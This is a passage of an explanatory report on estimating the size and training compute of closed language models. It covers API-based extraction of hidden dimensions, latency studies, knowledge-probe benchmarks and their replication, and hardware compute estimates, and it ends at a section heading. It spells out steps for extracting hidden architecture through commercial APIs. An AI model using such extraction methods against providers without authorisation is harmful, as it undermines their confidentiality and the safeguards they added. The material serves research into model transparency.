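Both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini's team told them about the method. An obvious defence is to stop customers using logit bias and log probabilities in the same request, which makes the measurement about ten times as expensive. Finlayson and colleagues point out that the measurement is still possible. Someone with logit bias alone can raise a token's score step by step until the model picks that token, which also reveals the original score.

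A developer could also fake the result by adding random dimensions to the last layer, too weak to affect the model's replies but strong enough to show up in the measurement. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024. There is no evidence that any developer does this, but a future measurement that the developer hasn't confirmed would deserve more caution than those from 2024.

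### From hidden dimension to parameter count

For a standard dense model, the parameter count is approximately

N ≈ 12 × layers × d²

The 12 comes from adding up the weights in the two parts of each layer. The attention part has four d-by-d tables of weights, or 4d² in total. The feed-forward part, which processes each token on its own, traditionally has two d-by-4d tables, or 8d². Many recent models use three narrower tables there, with about the same total. The formula omits the weights that convert tokens into numbers and back, which matter mostly in small models.

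*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of 39 open models, which can be used to check the formula. For example, OLMo-2-7B, from the research institute AI2, has 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The formula gives 6.4 billion parameters, and the conversion weights add 0.8 billion, for a total close to the actual 7.3 billion.

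Finlayson and colleagues similarly inferred that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 are about that size. They argued that a very different number would make the model unusually narrow or wide for its size, and such models often perform worse. With 32 layers, the formula gives about 6.4 billion parameters for a hidden dimension of 4,096 and 8.2 billion for 4,608. Both values are far below the 20 billion in the withdrawn CodeFusion paper, although a mixture of experts could have 20 billion parameters in total and 7 billion active.

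A mixture of experts breaks the inference because a developer can add experts without changing the hidden dimension or the number of layers. The models in this table all have a hidden dimension of 2,048:

| Model | Layers | 12 × layers × d² | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.8 billion | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 0.8 billion | 1.3 billion | 6.9 billion |
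| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 1.4 billion | 1.7 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 1.8 billion | 3.1 billion | 3.1 billion |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2.4 billion | 3.4 billion | 30.5 billion |

The total ranges from 1.2 billion to 30.5 billion, so the hidden dimension alone is a poor guide to it. The active count stays much closer to the formula, even for the two mixtures of experts (OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B), because their developers made the experts small. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the eight experts that process a token are together three times as wide as the hidden dimension, much like the feed-forward part of a dense model. The same holds for the larger DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and a hidden dimension of 7,168. The formula gives 37.6 billion parameters, and 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active.

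This pattern helps estimate training compute, which depends on the active count, but developers don't have to follow it. Suppose a developer took Llama 3.1 8B, which also has a hidden dimension of 4,096, and replaced the feed-forward part of each layer with eight experts of the same size, two of which process each token. The model would have about 47 billion parameters, about 14 billion of them active. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had this design, the 7-billion estimate would be half the true active count.

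### NightVision: measuring with less access

According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers now reveal at most the log probability of the token the model produced, and no longer allow logit bias. In July 2026 they presented NightVision, a method that uses only this log probability and the response time to estimate a model's hidden dimension, number of layers (the depth) and parameter count.

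To find the hidden dimension, NightVision still needs a table of scores for the same tokens under many prompts. Without logit bias, it can only wait for the model to produce those tokens by chance. It therefore proceeds as follows:

1. It searches for 20,000 short strings of random characters, such as emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols, that leave the model very unsure what comes next.
2. It sends each string up to a million times at a temperature of 2, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more common, and records each token produced with its log probability.
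3. It discards prompts and tokens with missing entries until it has a complete table.
4. It looks for the point where the independent directions give way to rounding errors, and rounds the result up to a multiple of 128.

In this table the values fade gradually instead of dropping sharply, so the last step is much less exact than in 2024.

For the depth, NightVision uses the time to first token, which is the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the start of the reply. With a very long prompt, the model spends most of this time on attention. The delay is then roughly

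time ≈ β × layers × (prompt length)² × d + α

NightVision first measures open models of known size to find β and α, which reflect the hardware and software. It then solves the equation for the number of layers in the unknown model and calculates the parameter count with a more detailed version of the formula above.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The average error for the hidden dimension was 23%, and 9% for mixture-of-experts models. Four estimates were exact and 12 were within 10%. For models above 3 billion parameters, estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100% because attention accounts for less of the delay.

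The 53% figure assumes the hidden dimension is already known. When NightVision had to estimate it, the average errors for larger models were about 40% for the hidden dimension, 25% for depth and 65% for the parameter count. A parameter estimate with that much error would still be useful for a closed model, because estimates from speed and price differ so widely.

But Ellis and colleagues did not try NightVision on any closed model, and there are several obstacles to doing so, starting with access. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message that GPT-5 models typically return, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", though GPT-5.1 still returned some log probabilities. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found that GPT-5 nano accepts only the default temperature of 1. Even with a well-chosen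 prompt, the 100 most likely tokens can take up 68% of the probability at a temperature of 1, compared with 14% at a temperature of 2, so NightVision would need far more samples.

Cost is another obstacle. NightVision typically needed about 400 billion tokens to estimate the hidden dimension with less than 30% error, and used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method. At $5 per million tokens, Anthropic's input price for Claude Opus, 400 billion tokens would cost $2 million. Frontier models may also be wider than any in the test, where the largest hidden dimension was 4,096. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has that width, even the maximum of about 800 billion tokens was too few, and NightVision placed the hidden dimension between 1,655 and 3,077.

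The timing step is also hard to apply to commercial models. Ellis and colleagues ran each model on a single chip and sent it one request at a time. They could correct for a switch between two types of Nvidia chip, but a commercial service spreads a model over an unknown number of chips and handles many customers at once. The equation also assumes that every layer uses full attention, in which each token attends to all the earlier ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use a kind of attention that takes less compute in most layers, and they didn't fit the same line as the others.

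### Epoch's study of long prompts

Some closed models probably also use attention that takes less compute. In September 2026 Epoch AI published measurements of the time to first token for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same price per token at any prompt length, and Epoch wanted to know whether the delays differed in a similar way.

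Epoch sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, switched reasoning off and asked for a one-word reply. Each prompt contained a new 16-digit number near the start, so that the service couldn't reuse its work from an earlier request. Epoch then fitted a curve to the delays for each model:

time = α + βx + γx²

Here x is the prompt length in millions of tokens, and time is in seconds. If γ is zero, the delay grows linearly with prompt length. If γ is positive, each additional token adds more delay than the one before.

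| Model | β | γ | 95% range for γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.5 | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20.4 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

For Terra, 10,000 more tokens add 0.07 seconds to the delay for a prompt of 100,000 tokens, but 0.22 seconds for a prompt of a million. For Sonnet, they add 0.13 seconds at either length. Sonnet clearly differs from the two GPT models, but the result for Opus is weaker because its delays varied so much that the range for γ includes Terra's value. A straight line fits the Opus data well, but Epoch calls the curvature inconclusive.

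Under full attention, doubling the length of a prompt quadruples the work of relating its tokens to one another. Sonnet's delay grows almost linearly with prompt length, which suggests that full attention accounts for little of its work on long prompts. Several open models keep that share low by using full attention in only one layer out of four, or by letting tokens attend only to a limited window of recent text. The delays don't show whether Anthropic uses one of these methods or something else.

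The GPT-5.6 models probably don't use full attention in every layer either. By Ellis and colleagues' formula, the quadratic part of the computation overtakes the linear part at about 16,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, which does use full attention in every layer. In Epoch's fits, this happens at about 690,000 tokens for Terra and 1.1 million for Sol. The crossover comes later in wider models, but a model with full attention in every layer would have to be over 40 times as wide as Llama 3.1 8B for it to come at 690,000 tokens. More likely, OpenAI uses attention that takes less compute in many layers, as it did in its open gpt-oss models, and keeps more full attention than Anthropic does.

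NightVision's timing step therefore can't work on Sonnet 5. It calculates depth from the quadratic part of the delay, which is close to zero for Sonnet, so its estimate would be almost no layers. To use it on the GPT models, an analyst would first have to know what share of the layers uses full attention.

Epoch does not estimate model size from these delays. In principle, the linear part of the delay depends on size, because processing a prompt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. A straight line fitted to the Opus 5 data rises by about 22 seconds per million tokens. If Anthropic ran each request on eight Nvidia H100s at half their 8-bit peak speed, that would imply about 87 billion active parameters. With 64 chips, it would imply about 700 billion. The delay therefore does little to narrow the range of possible sizes.

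Comparing two models from one developer removes some of this uncertainty. Sol's β is about twice Terra's, so Sol would have roughly twice as many active parameters if OpenAI served both on the same hardware in the same way. But delays can differ even between successive versions of one model. Epoch later found that GPT-6.1 Sol took 77% longer than GPT-6 Sol to start replying to a prompt of 50,000 tokens, and 13% less time at 850,000. OpenAI could have changed the model's size, its attention design or the way it is served. OpenAI describes improving its serving software as "a continuous feedback loop", so the same model's delays may also change from month to month.

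## Inferring size from what a model has memorised

What a model remembers depends on its weights, not on the hardware that runs it. A small model has less room for facts than a large one, so an outsider can estimate a model's size by asking it obscure questions or testing how well it recites famous books. Both methods estimate total rather than active parameters, and for some closed models their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

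### How many bits a parameter can hold

A model that has learned how to add doesn't need to store the answer to every sum. But no rule gives the founding year of a particular university, so a model that can recall the year must have stored it in its weights. If 256 years are equally likely, storing the right one takes eight bits, because eight yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it.

This gives a minimum size:

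total parameters ≥ bits of facts stored ÷ bits per parameter

Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compare measurements of how much a parameter can hold. The last column of the table shows what each value would mean for a model that had memorised a trillion bits of facts:

| Source of the value | Bits per parameter | Minimum total parameters |
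|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, mixtures of experts | 1.4 | 714 billion |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, dense models | 2 | 500 billion |
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 278 billion |
| Theoretical limit for 8-bit weights | about 8 | 125 billion |

The measured values differ by a factor of 2.6, partly because the two teams used different methods. A bigger obstacle is that counting every fact a model knows would take far too many questions. Researchers instead ask many open models the same sample of questions, measure how scores rise with size, and use that relationship to estimate the size of closed models from their scores.

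### Li's Incompressible Knowledge Probes

The best-known attempt is Incompressible Knowledge Probes, a benchmark that Bojie Li published in April 2026 and has since revised. Li is chief scientist of the AI assistant company Pine AI and is not the Li of Allen-Zhu and Li.

The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, with 200 in each. An easy question asks for the capital of Norway. A question in the fifth tier asks when the town of Eliot in Maine was founded, and one in the seventh asks which country contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill. Li used a language model to write many of the easier questions. All the questions in the three most obscure tiers come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or concern little-known computer scientists. For each scientist, the model has to name the person's research field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

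Li assigned the tiers by testing six models of increasing size, from a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if Qwen 3 32B answered it correctly and the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B didn't. The seventh tier is for questions that none of the six could answer. Li dropped about 15% of the candidate questions because a smaller model got them right and a larger one got them wrong, which usually meant the questions were ambiguous.

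In the revised version, a correct answer earns one point. Naming a researcher's field without any supporting detail earns half a point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earns nothing. The overall score is the average of the seven tier averages. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions)

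Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to a model's score. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

To test the formula, Li removed one model at a time, refitted the line to the rest and estimated the missing model's size. The median error was a factor of 1.48. The estimates were within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. The 90% interval extends about 3.2× in either direction. Some errors were much larger. The formula put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

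Ordinary benchmarks are worse for estimating size because models of a given size keep getting better at them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, open models of the same size gained about 2 points per month. Li found no clear improvement over time on his own questions, and Benjamin and Lawrence got the same result when they repeated the test with several statistical controls. An analyst can therefore reasonably use such questions to compare a closed model from 2026 with open models from 2024.

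### From a score to a size

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in the revised version. The estimate of its size follows in four steps:

1. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 leaves 0.584.
2. Dividing 0.584 by 0.159 gives 3.673.
3. Ten to the power of 3.673 is about 4,700, so the estimate is 4.7 trillion total parameters.
4. Dividing and multiplying by 3.2 gives a 90% interval of about 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

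Because the formula uses a logarithm, small differences in score change the size estimate a lot. One percentage point changes it by 16%, and five points, or roughly 65 questions, double it.

GPT-5.5 is also far outside the range that Li could check. The largest open model in the fit, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Li had only two reference points at about a trillion or more. He warns that estimates above 1 trillion are less certain than the factor of 3.2 suggests.

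The Grok models offer a limited check on closed models, since Elon Musk has given their sizes in public and Li didn't use them in the fit:

| Model | Total parameters according to Musk | Li's estimate | Li's 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion | 2.1 trillion | 0.6–6.6 trillion |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.2–2.2 trillion |

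All three estimates are within a factor of about 1.5 of Musk's figures. That is a good result, although Grok 3 and Grok 4 count as one test because they share a base model.

The formula can't settle the older dispute over GPT-4o's size. GPT-4o's score of 65.4% corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, with an interval from about 120 billion to 1.2 trillion. That interval includes both Epoch AI's estimate of 200 billion and the 600 billion that Dylan Patel mentioned.

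### Why recall depends on total parameters

Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models in Li's fit, total parameters explain recall better than active parameters do (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41). This is consistent with facts being spread over all the experts.

Benjamin and Lawrence think the gap between the two R² values overstates the difference. Most of the mixtures of experts in Li's original version had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a quantity that varies so little can't explain much variation in scores. When they compared prediction errors instead, the median error was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

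They still agree with Li's conclusion, because a mixture of experts with 600 billion total parameters recalled facts about as well as a dense model of that size. The choice between total and active parameters matters for a model like DeepSeek-V3, for which Li's formula predicts a score of 69% from its 671 billion total parameters but only 49% from its 37 billion active ones.

### The replication

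Li's headline estimates in April 2026 were much higher, at 9.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6. Benjamin and Lawrence reran his code and found two main problems.

The first was in the scoring. At that time a model lost a full point for each wrong answer, so one that guessed a lot could get a negative score in the harder tiers. Li wrote that he had kept these negative scores, but his code replaced them with zero. This "floor" mostly helped small models, which guess wrongly more often. Without it, the average score for models with under 1 billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while the average for models with over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51.

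Raising the small models' scores flattens the line, so the same difference in score corresponds to a larger difference in size. Ten extra points multiplied the estimated size by about 4.8 with the floor, compared with about 2.3 without it.

The other problem was the questions, 131 of which (9.4%) Benjamin and Lawrence flagged as ambiguous. In 86 cases, at least two well-cited researchers shared the name in the question. The other 45 concerned places, institutions or other entities that share their names with several others. For example, one question asked which country contains Cape Simpson, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name. Some answers were doubtful for other reasons. Li's answer key listed Dan Suciu under programming languages, although his most cited work is on databases.

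After removing both the floor and the flagged questions, they got about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 instead of 9.7 trillion, and about 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. They took these large changes as evidence that the method was too sensitive to choices Li had barely discussed, and didn't present the new figures as better estimates of the true sizes.

Scores without a floor aren't obviously more accurate. Removing the floor reduced R² from 0.917 to 0.815 and widened the 90% interval from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7. One commenter objected that the scoring formula is arbitrary anyway, and that the change made the method worse at predicting the sizes of open models. This is a fair objection to the estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters, but it doesn't make the 9.7 trillion estimate reliable, because a good fit to models of up to 1.6 trillion parameters is weak evidence about a model several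 times larger.

Li largely accepted the criticism. In a comment on *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, he wrote that his AI agents had produced the paper, code and questions in about four days, with no outside review. He then re-estimated the size of GPT-5.5 with different penalties, with and without the floor, and with either all open models or only mixtures of experts. The results ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. "Given this spread, no single point estimate is honest," he wrote, adding that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

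### What the revision fixed

Li's revision removes the penalty for wrong answers, so no tier score can be negative and the floor makes no difference. He also removed 89 ambiguous questions, fewer than the 131 that Benjamin and Lawrence flagged, because his criteria for ambiguity were stricter. This improved the fit slightly and changed the estimates for individual frontier models by less than 5%. He now gives ranges for closed models and warns against treating the central values as precise.

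These changes meet the two main criticisms, but the choice of scoring rule still matters. Li reports what the revised data would give for GPT-5.5 under other rules:

| Points for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | R² | 90% interval factor | Estimate for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Li's choice) | makes no difference | 0.910 | 3.2× | 4.7 trillion |
| −0.5 | yes | 0.935 | 2.7× | 4.6 trillion |
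| −0.5 | no | 0.905 | 3.3× | 2.2 trillion |
| −1 | yes | 0.934 | 2.7× | 4.9 trillion |
| −1 | no | 0.830 | 5.4× | 1.5 trillion |
| −2 | no | 0.723 | 9.9× | 1.0 trillion |

Using no penalty, as Li does, fits the open models about as well as using a half-point penalty without a floor, but it gives an estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters rather than 2.2 trillion. Li prefers no penalty because it leaves fewer settings that someone could adjust to get a desired answer. That is a reasonable principle, but it doesn't make the higher estimate more likely to be true.

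The estimate has also changed for reasons that are less clear. In his reply on LessWrong, Li calculated that scoring without a penalty would put GPT-5.5 at 7.6 trillion parameters, but the revision, which scores the same way, puts it at 4.7 trillion. Removing ambiguous questions can explain only a small part of this drop. The revision also uses 93 open models instead of 89, which may account for some of it.

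Other problems remain. Benjamin and Lawrence were concerned that the hard questions were too similar to one another, and 43% of the questions in the top three tiers are still about computer scientists. A model trained on more academic text would therefore appear larger. Li again had a coding agent run the experiments and write the text. One appendix still describes a full-point penalty for wrong answers, though the main text says he no longer uses it.

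### Refusals and the shrinking Claude Opus

Li's scoring treats a model that declines to answer in the same way as one that doesn't know. This has a large effect on Anthropic's models, which often refuse when they are unsure. The estimates for recent versions of Claude Opus, without extended reasoning ("thinking") before the answer, are:

| Version | Score | Estimated total parameters |
|---|---|---|
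| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 892 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.5% | 1.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.6% | 538 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion |

Li rejects the literal reading of the estimates, that Opus shrank by more than 80% between versions 4.6 and 4.8, because the later versions refuse to answer far more often. Most of the decline disappears under a mild penalty for wrong answers. A penalty lowers the scores of models that guess, including many of the open models in the fit, and so raises the estimates for models that refuse. With a two-point penalty, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion, while the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which almost never refuses, falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion.

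Two Claude Sonnet models show the effect of refusals even more clearly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions in the fifth tier and scored 72.6% overall. Its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85% of them and scored 51.1%. Li's formula gives estimates of about 1.1 trillion parameters for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 49 billion for Sonnet 4. A 22-fold reduction is hard to believe, although Anthropic could have released a smaller model under the same name.

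The same weights can give very different size estimates depending on whether thinking is switched on. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 70.7% with thinking, which implies about 850 billion parameters. Without thinking it scored 14.6 points less, which implies about 100 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points less without thinking, and the formula then put it at about a tenth of its published size.

None of this proves that Opus stayed the same size. Li also compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave, on the theory that two versions built on the same weights will often make the same mistakes. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both got 15 of the hardest questions wrong but never gave the same wrong answer, which suggests that Anthropic retrained the model or changed it substantially. The evidence is weak because there were so few questions, and a retrained model could be larger, smaller or the same size.

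If a model refuses often, its estimate is best read as a lower bound. The estimate for Opus 4.6 with thinking is 1.6 trillion parameters, with an interval of 0.5 to 5.1 trillion. Musk's figure of 5 trillion for an unspecified version of Opus is just inside that interval.

Another commenter on the LessWrong post expected the method to increasingly underestimate sizes, because developers gain little by training on very obscure facts and may use more synthetic data instead. Web search would make the method overestimate sizes, since a model could look up answers it hadn't memorised. Li thinks this is unlikely to have happened so far, because no model answered more than about 28% of the questions in the seventh tier.

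### Next-word accuracy on famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models by giving them short fragments of famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and asking for the next word. This test doesn't need obscure questions, and no one has to judge whether an answer is correct. Nearly every developer's training data contains these texts many times over, so differences in recall should mostly reflect the model's size rather than its data.

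The method works as follows:

1. It uses 37 famous texts and four recent, obscure ones for comparison.
2. From each text it takes 600 fragments at random positions, 100 for each of six lengths between 4 and 24 tokens.
3. It asks for the next word with five differently worded prompts and counts the answer as correct if any of the five produces the right word. This takes 123,000 prompts per model.
4. It records the accuracy for each famous text and fragment length, both as measured and after subtracting the accuracy on the obscure texts, which removes some of the model's general skill at predicting words.
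5. It reduces the resulting 444 numbers to a single score, z, using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of measurements on which the models differ most.

Nikolić calibrated the score on 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, and found

parameters in billions = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

with an R² of 0.95. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of 2. This is a better result than Li's, but Li's reference models covered a much wider range of sizes and included mixtures of experts.

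Because closed models may be mixtures of experts, Nikolić calculates two lower bounds on their size and takes the higher one, rather than using the formula to give a best estimate. The first is half the size that the formula gives. The second comes from comparing the closed model with each of the 19 dense models, text by text. If the closed model does better on enough texts, and by a wide enough margin, that the result is unlikely to be due to chance, he assumes that it has more total parameters than the dense model.

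He tested this on 16 open mixtures of experts, and none of the bounds exceeded the true size. They ranged from 11% to 86% of it:

| Model | True total parameters | Lower bound | Share of true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 176 billion | 151 billion | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 670 billion | 405 billion | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1,000 billion | 405 billion | 40% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 222 billion | 30% |
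| MiMo-V2-Pro | 1,000 billion | 111 billion | 11% |

An analyst can't turn a bound into an estimate by multiplying it by a typical factor, because the right factor ranges from 1.2 to 9. The bounds are probably sound in most cases, but 16 tests are not many. If the method failed for one model in ten, it would have had almost a 20% chance of passing all 16.

### The bounds for closed models

Nikolić applied the method to 21 closed models. The table sets some of his bounds beside the sizes that Li's revised formula gives:

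| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Size from Li's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 770 billion |
| GPT-5.3 | 217 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion |
| GPT-4o | 111 billion | 390 billion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 billion | 28 billion |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 billion | 245 billion |

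Gemini 3 Flash also has a bound of 405 billion, almost four times the 104 billion for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest Qwen model in the test, Qwen3.6 Max, has a bound of 104 billion. Nikolić couldn't test Google's Pro models or OpenAI's o-series because users can't turn off reasoning in those models.

Several models share the same bound because of the reference models Nikolić had. The largest dense ones have 104, 111, 124 and 405 billion parameters, with nothing between the last two. When he compares a closed model with them directly, its bound can only be the size of one of the reference models, so it can't be above 405 billion. He recognises this limit for Claude Sonnet. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have bounds of 111 billion, and he suggests from this that OpenAI has kept its models under a "strict parameter ceiling". MiMo-V2-Pro has the same bound but a trillion parameters, so one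 of the OpenAI models could easily be several times larger than another.

Most of Nikolić's lower bounds are compatible with Li's estimates, since a model with at least 111 billion parameters could have 2 trillion. Claude Haiku 4.5 is an exception, with a bound above Li's central estimate but still within his interval. Between Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Nikolić's bound rises from 35 to 49 billion, while Li's estimate falls from about 78 to 28 billion. Nikolić attributes the fall in Li's estimate to stricter refusals, which affect his own method less because few models refuse to complete a line from *Hamlet*.

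The estimates for GPT-3.5 Turbo are harder to explain. Nikolić's formula gives 17 billion parameters before he halves it for the bound, and Li's gives 245 billion. The hidden dimension that researchers measured through OpenAI's API in 2024 suggests about 7 billion active parameters, which fits well with Nikolić's figure. It would fit Li's only if GPT-3.5 Turbo were a very sparse mixture of experts, with about 3% of its weights active, which would have been unusual at the time. Li's method probably overestimates this model's size, perhaps because the model guesses freely and some of its guesses are right.

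### From total to active parameters

The 6ND rule needs active parameters, so an analyst has to multiply an estimate of the total by the share that is active:

N = total parameters × share active per token

Recall says almost nothing about this share, so analysts have to borrow it from models whose design they know:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
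| Kimi K2 | 1,000 billion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B-A47B | 300 billion | 47 billion | 16% |
| GPT-4 (leaked) | 1,800 billion | 280 billion | 16% |

For a recent closed model with over a trillion parameters, an active share of about 5% is a reasonable central assumption, since the three open models above with more than 600 billion parameters range from 3% to 6%. A range of 3% to 16% allows for closed developers building less sparse models, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 if the leak is right. A closed model could still fall outside this range, because developers choose the share partly to suit their own chips and customers.

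For GPT-5.5, the active parameter count then depends on both Li's interval and the assumed share:

| Total parameters | 3.2% active | 5.5% active | 16% active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 trillion (bottom of interval) | 48 billion | 83 billion | 240 billion |
| 4.7 trillion (central estimate) | 150 billion | 260 billion | 750 billion |
| 15.1 trillion (top of interval) | 480 billion | 830 billion | 2,400 billion |

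With 30 trillion training tokens, the middle of the table implies a training compute of 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The lowest and highest corners give 8.6 × 10²⁴ and 4.3 × 10²⁶, which differ by a factor of 50. Both corners are unlikely, because they require the size and the share to both be at the low end of their plausible ranges, or both at the high end.

Lower bounds on total parameters are even less helpful for estimating compute. If Claude Opus 4.6 were as sparse as Kimi K2, Nikolić's lower bound of 433 billion total parameters would mean at least 14 billion active parameters, which is far below every estimate based on the model's speed or price.

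Recall can still help test those estimates. The highest gives Opus 650 billion active parameters, which would be 41% of the 1.6 trillion total that Li's formula gives for Opus 4.6. That is a much larger share than in any model in the table of known designs. At the top of Li's interval, 5.1 trillion, the share would be a more ordinary 13%. An analyst who accepts 650 billion therefore has to assume that Opus is far larger than the formula estimates from its answers, which is possible because Opus refuses so often.

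## Estimating compute from hardware, cost and benchmark scores

Analysts can estimate training compute from hardware, cost or benchmark scores without first estimating the model's size, the share of its parameters that is active, or its token count. Starting from speed, price or memorised facts requires all three estimates, and each adds error. Hardware, cost and benchmark scores also introduce errors, but the resulting compute figure can expose a bad guess about the size or token count.

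### The hardware formula

The hardware method calculates how much arithmetic the chips could have done:

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Manufacturers publish each chip's peak speed, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. With 16-bit numbers, an Nvidia A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second and an H100 at 989 trillion.

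Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the guide to its database, estimates the training compute of ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI reported that training the largest version took about 2,500 days of chip time on Nvidia V100s, but didn't give the number format or the utilisation. Epoch assumed 16-bit numbers, for which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations per second, and 30% utilisation. Multiplying the chip time by the peak speed and the utilisation gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Because the calculation uses total chip time, it doesn't require the number of chips or the length of the training run.

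An unknown number format can affect a compute estimate more than the utilisation does. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, reports one week of training on one V100, but not the number format or whether the training used the chip's specialised matrix circuits. Epoch thinks this missing information alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

### GPT-4

Epoch's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which it bases on the training hardware and duration. *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online repost of the 2023 leak, lists about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, also gives 90 to 100 days, drawing on Epoch's database. The calculation is:

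1. In 95 days, 25,000 chips accumulate 2.05 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time.
2. At 312 trillion operations per second, they could do at most 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations.
3. At 33% utilisation, they do 2.1 × 10²⁵.

The ends of the leaked ranges give 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵.

The 6ND rule gives almost the same answer, 2.2 × 10²⁵, with the leaked 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens. The two calculations are probably not independent, although tmychow's Substack essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* presents them as separate approaches. Dividing the 6ND result by the chips' maximum output gives a utilisation of 32% over 100 days and 36% over 90 days, which are exactly the ends of the leaked range. Whoever compiled the leak probably worked out the utilisation from the parameter and token counts, in which case the hardware calculation just reproduces the 6ND result.

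Two other clues suggest a slightly higher figure. The startup Inflection AI reported 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its Inflection-2 model and said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's compute. If Inflection-2.5 used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, as Epoch assumes, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But Inflection may have taken its figure for GPT-4's compute from the same leak. OpenAI has also tended to increase compute about a hundredfold with each full version number, and tmychow applies this to GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to get 3 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4.

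### How much utilisation matters

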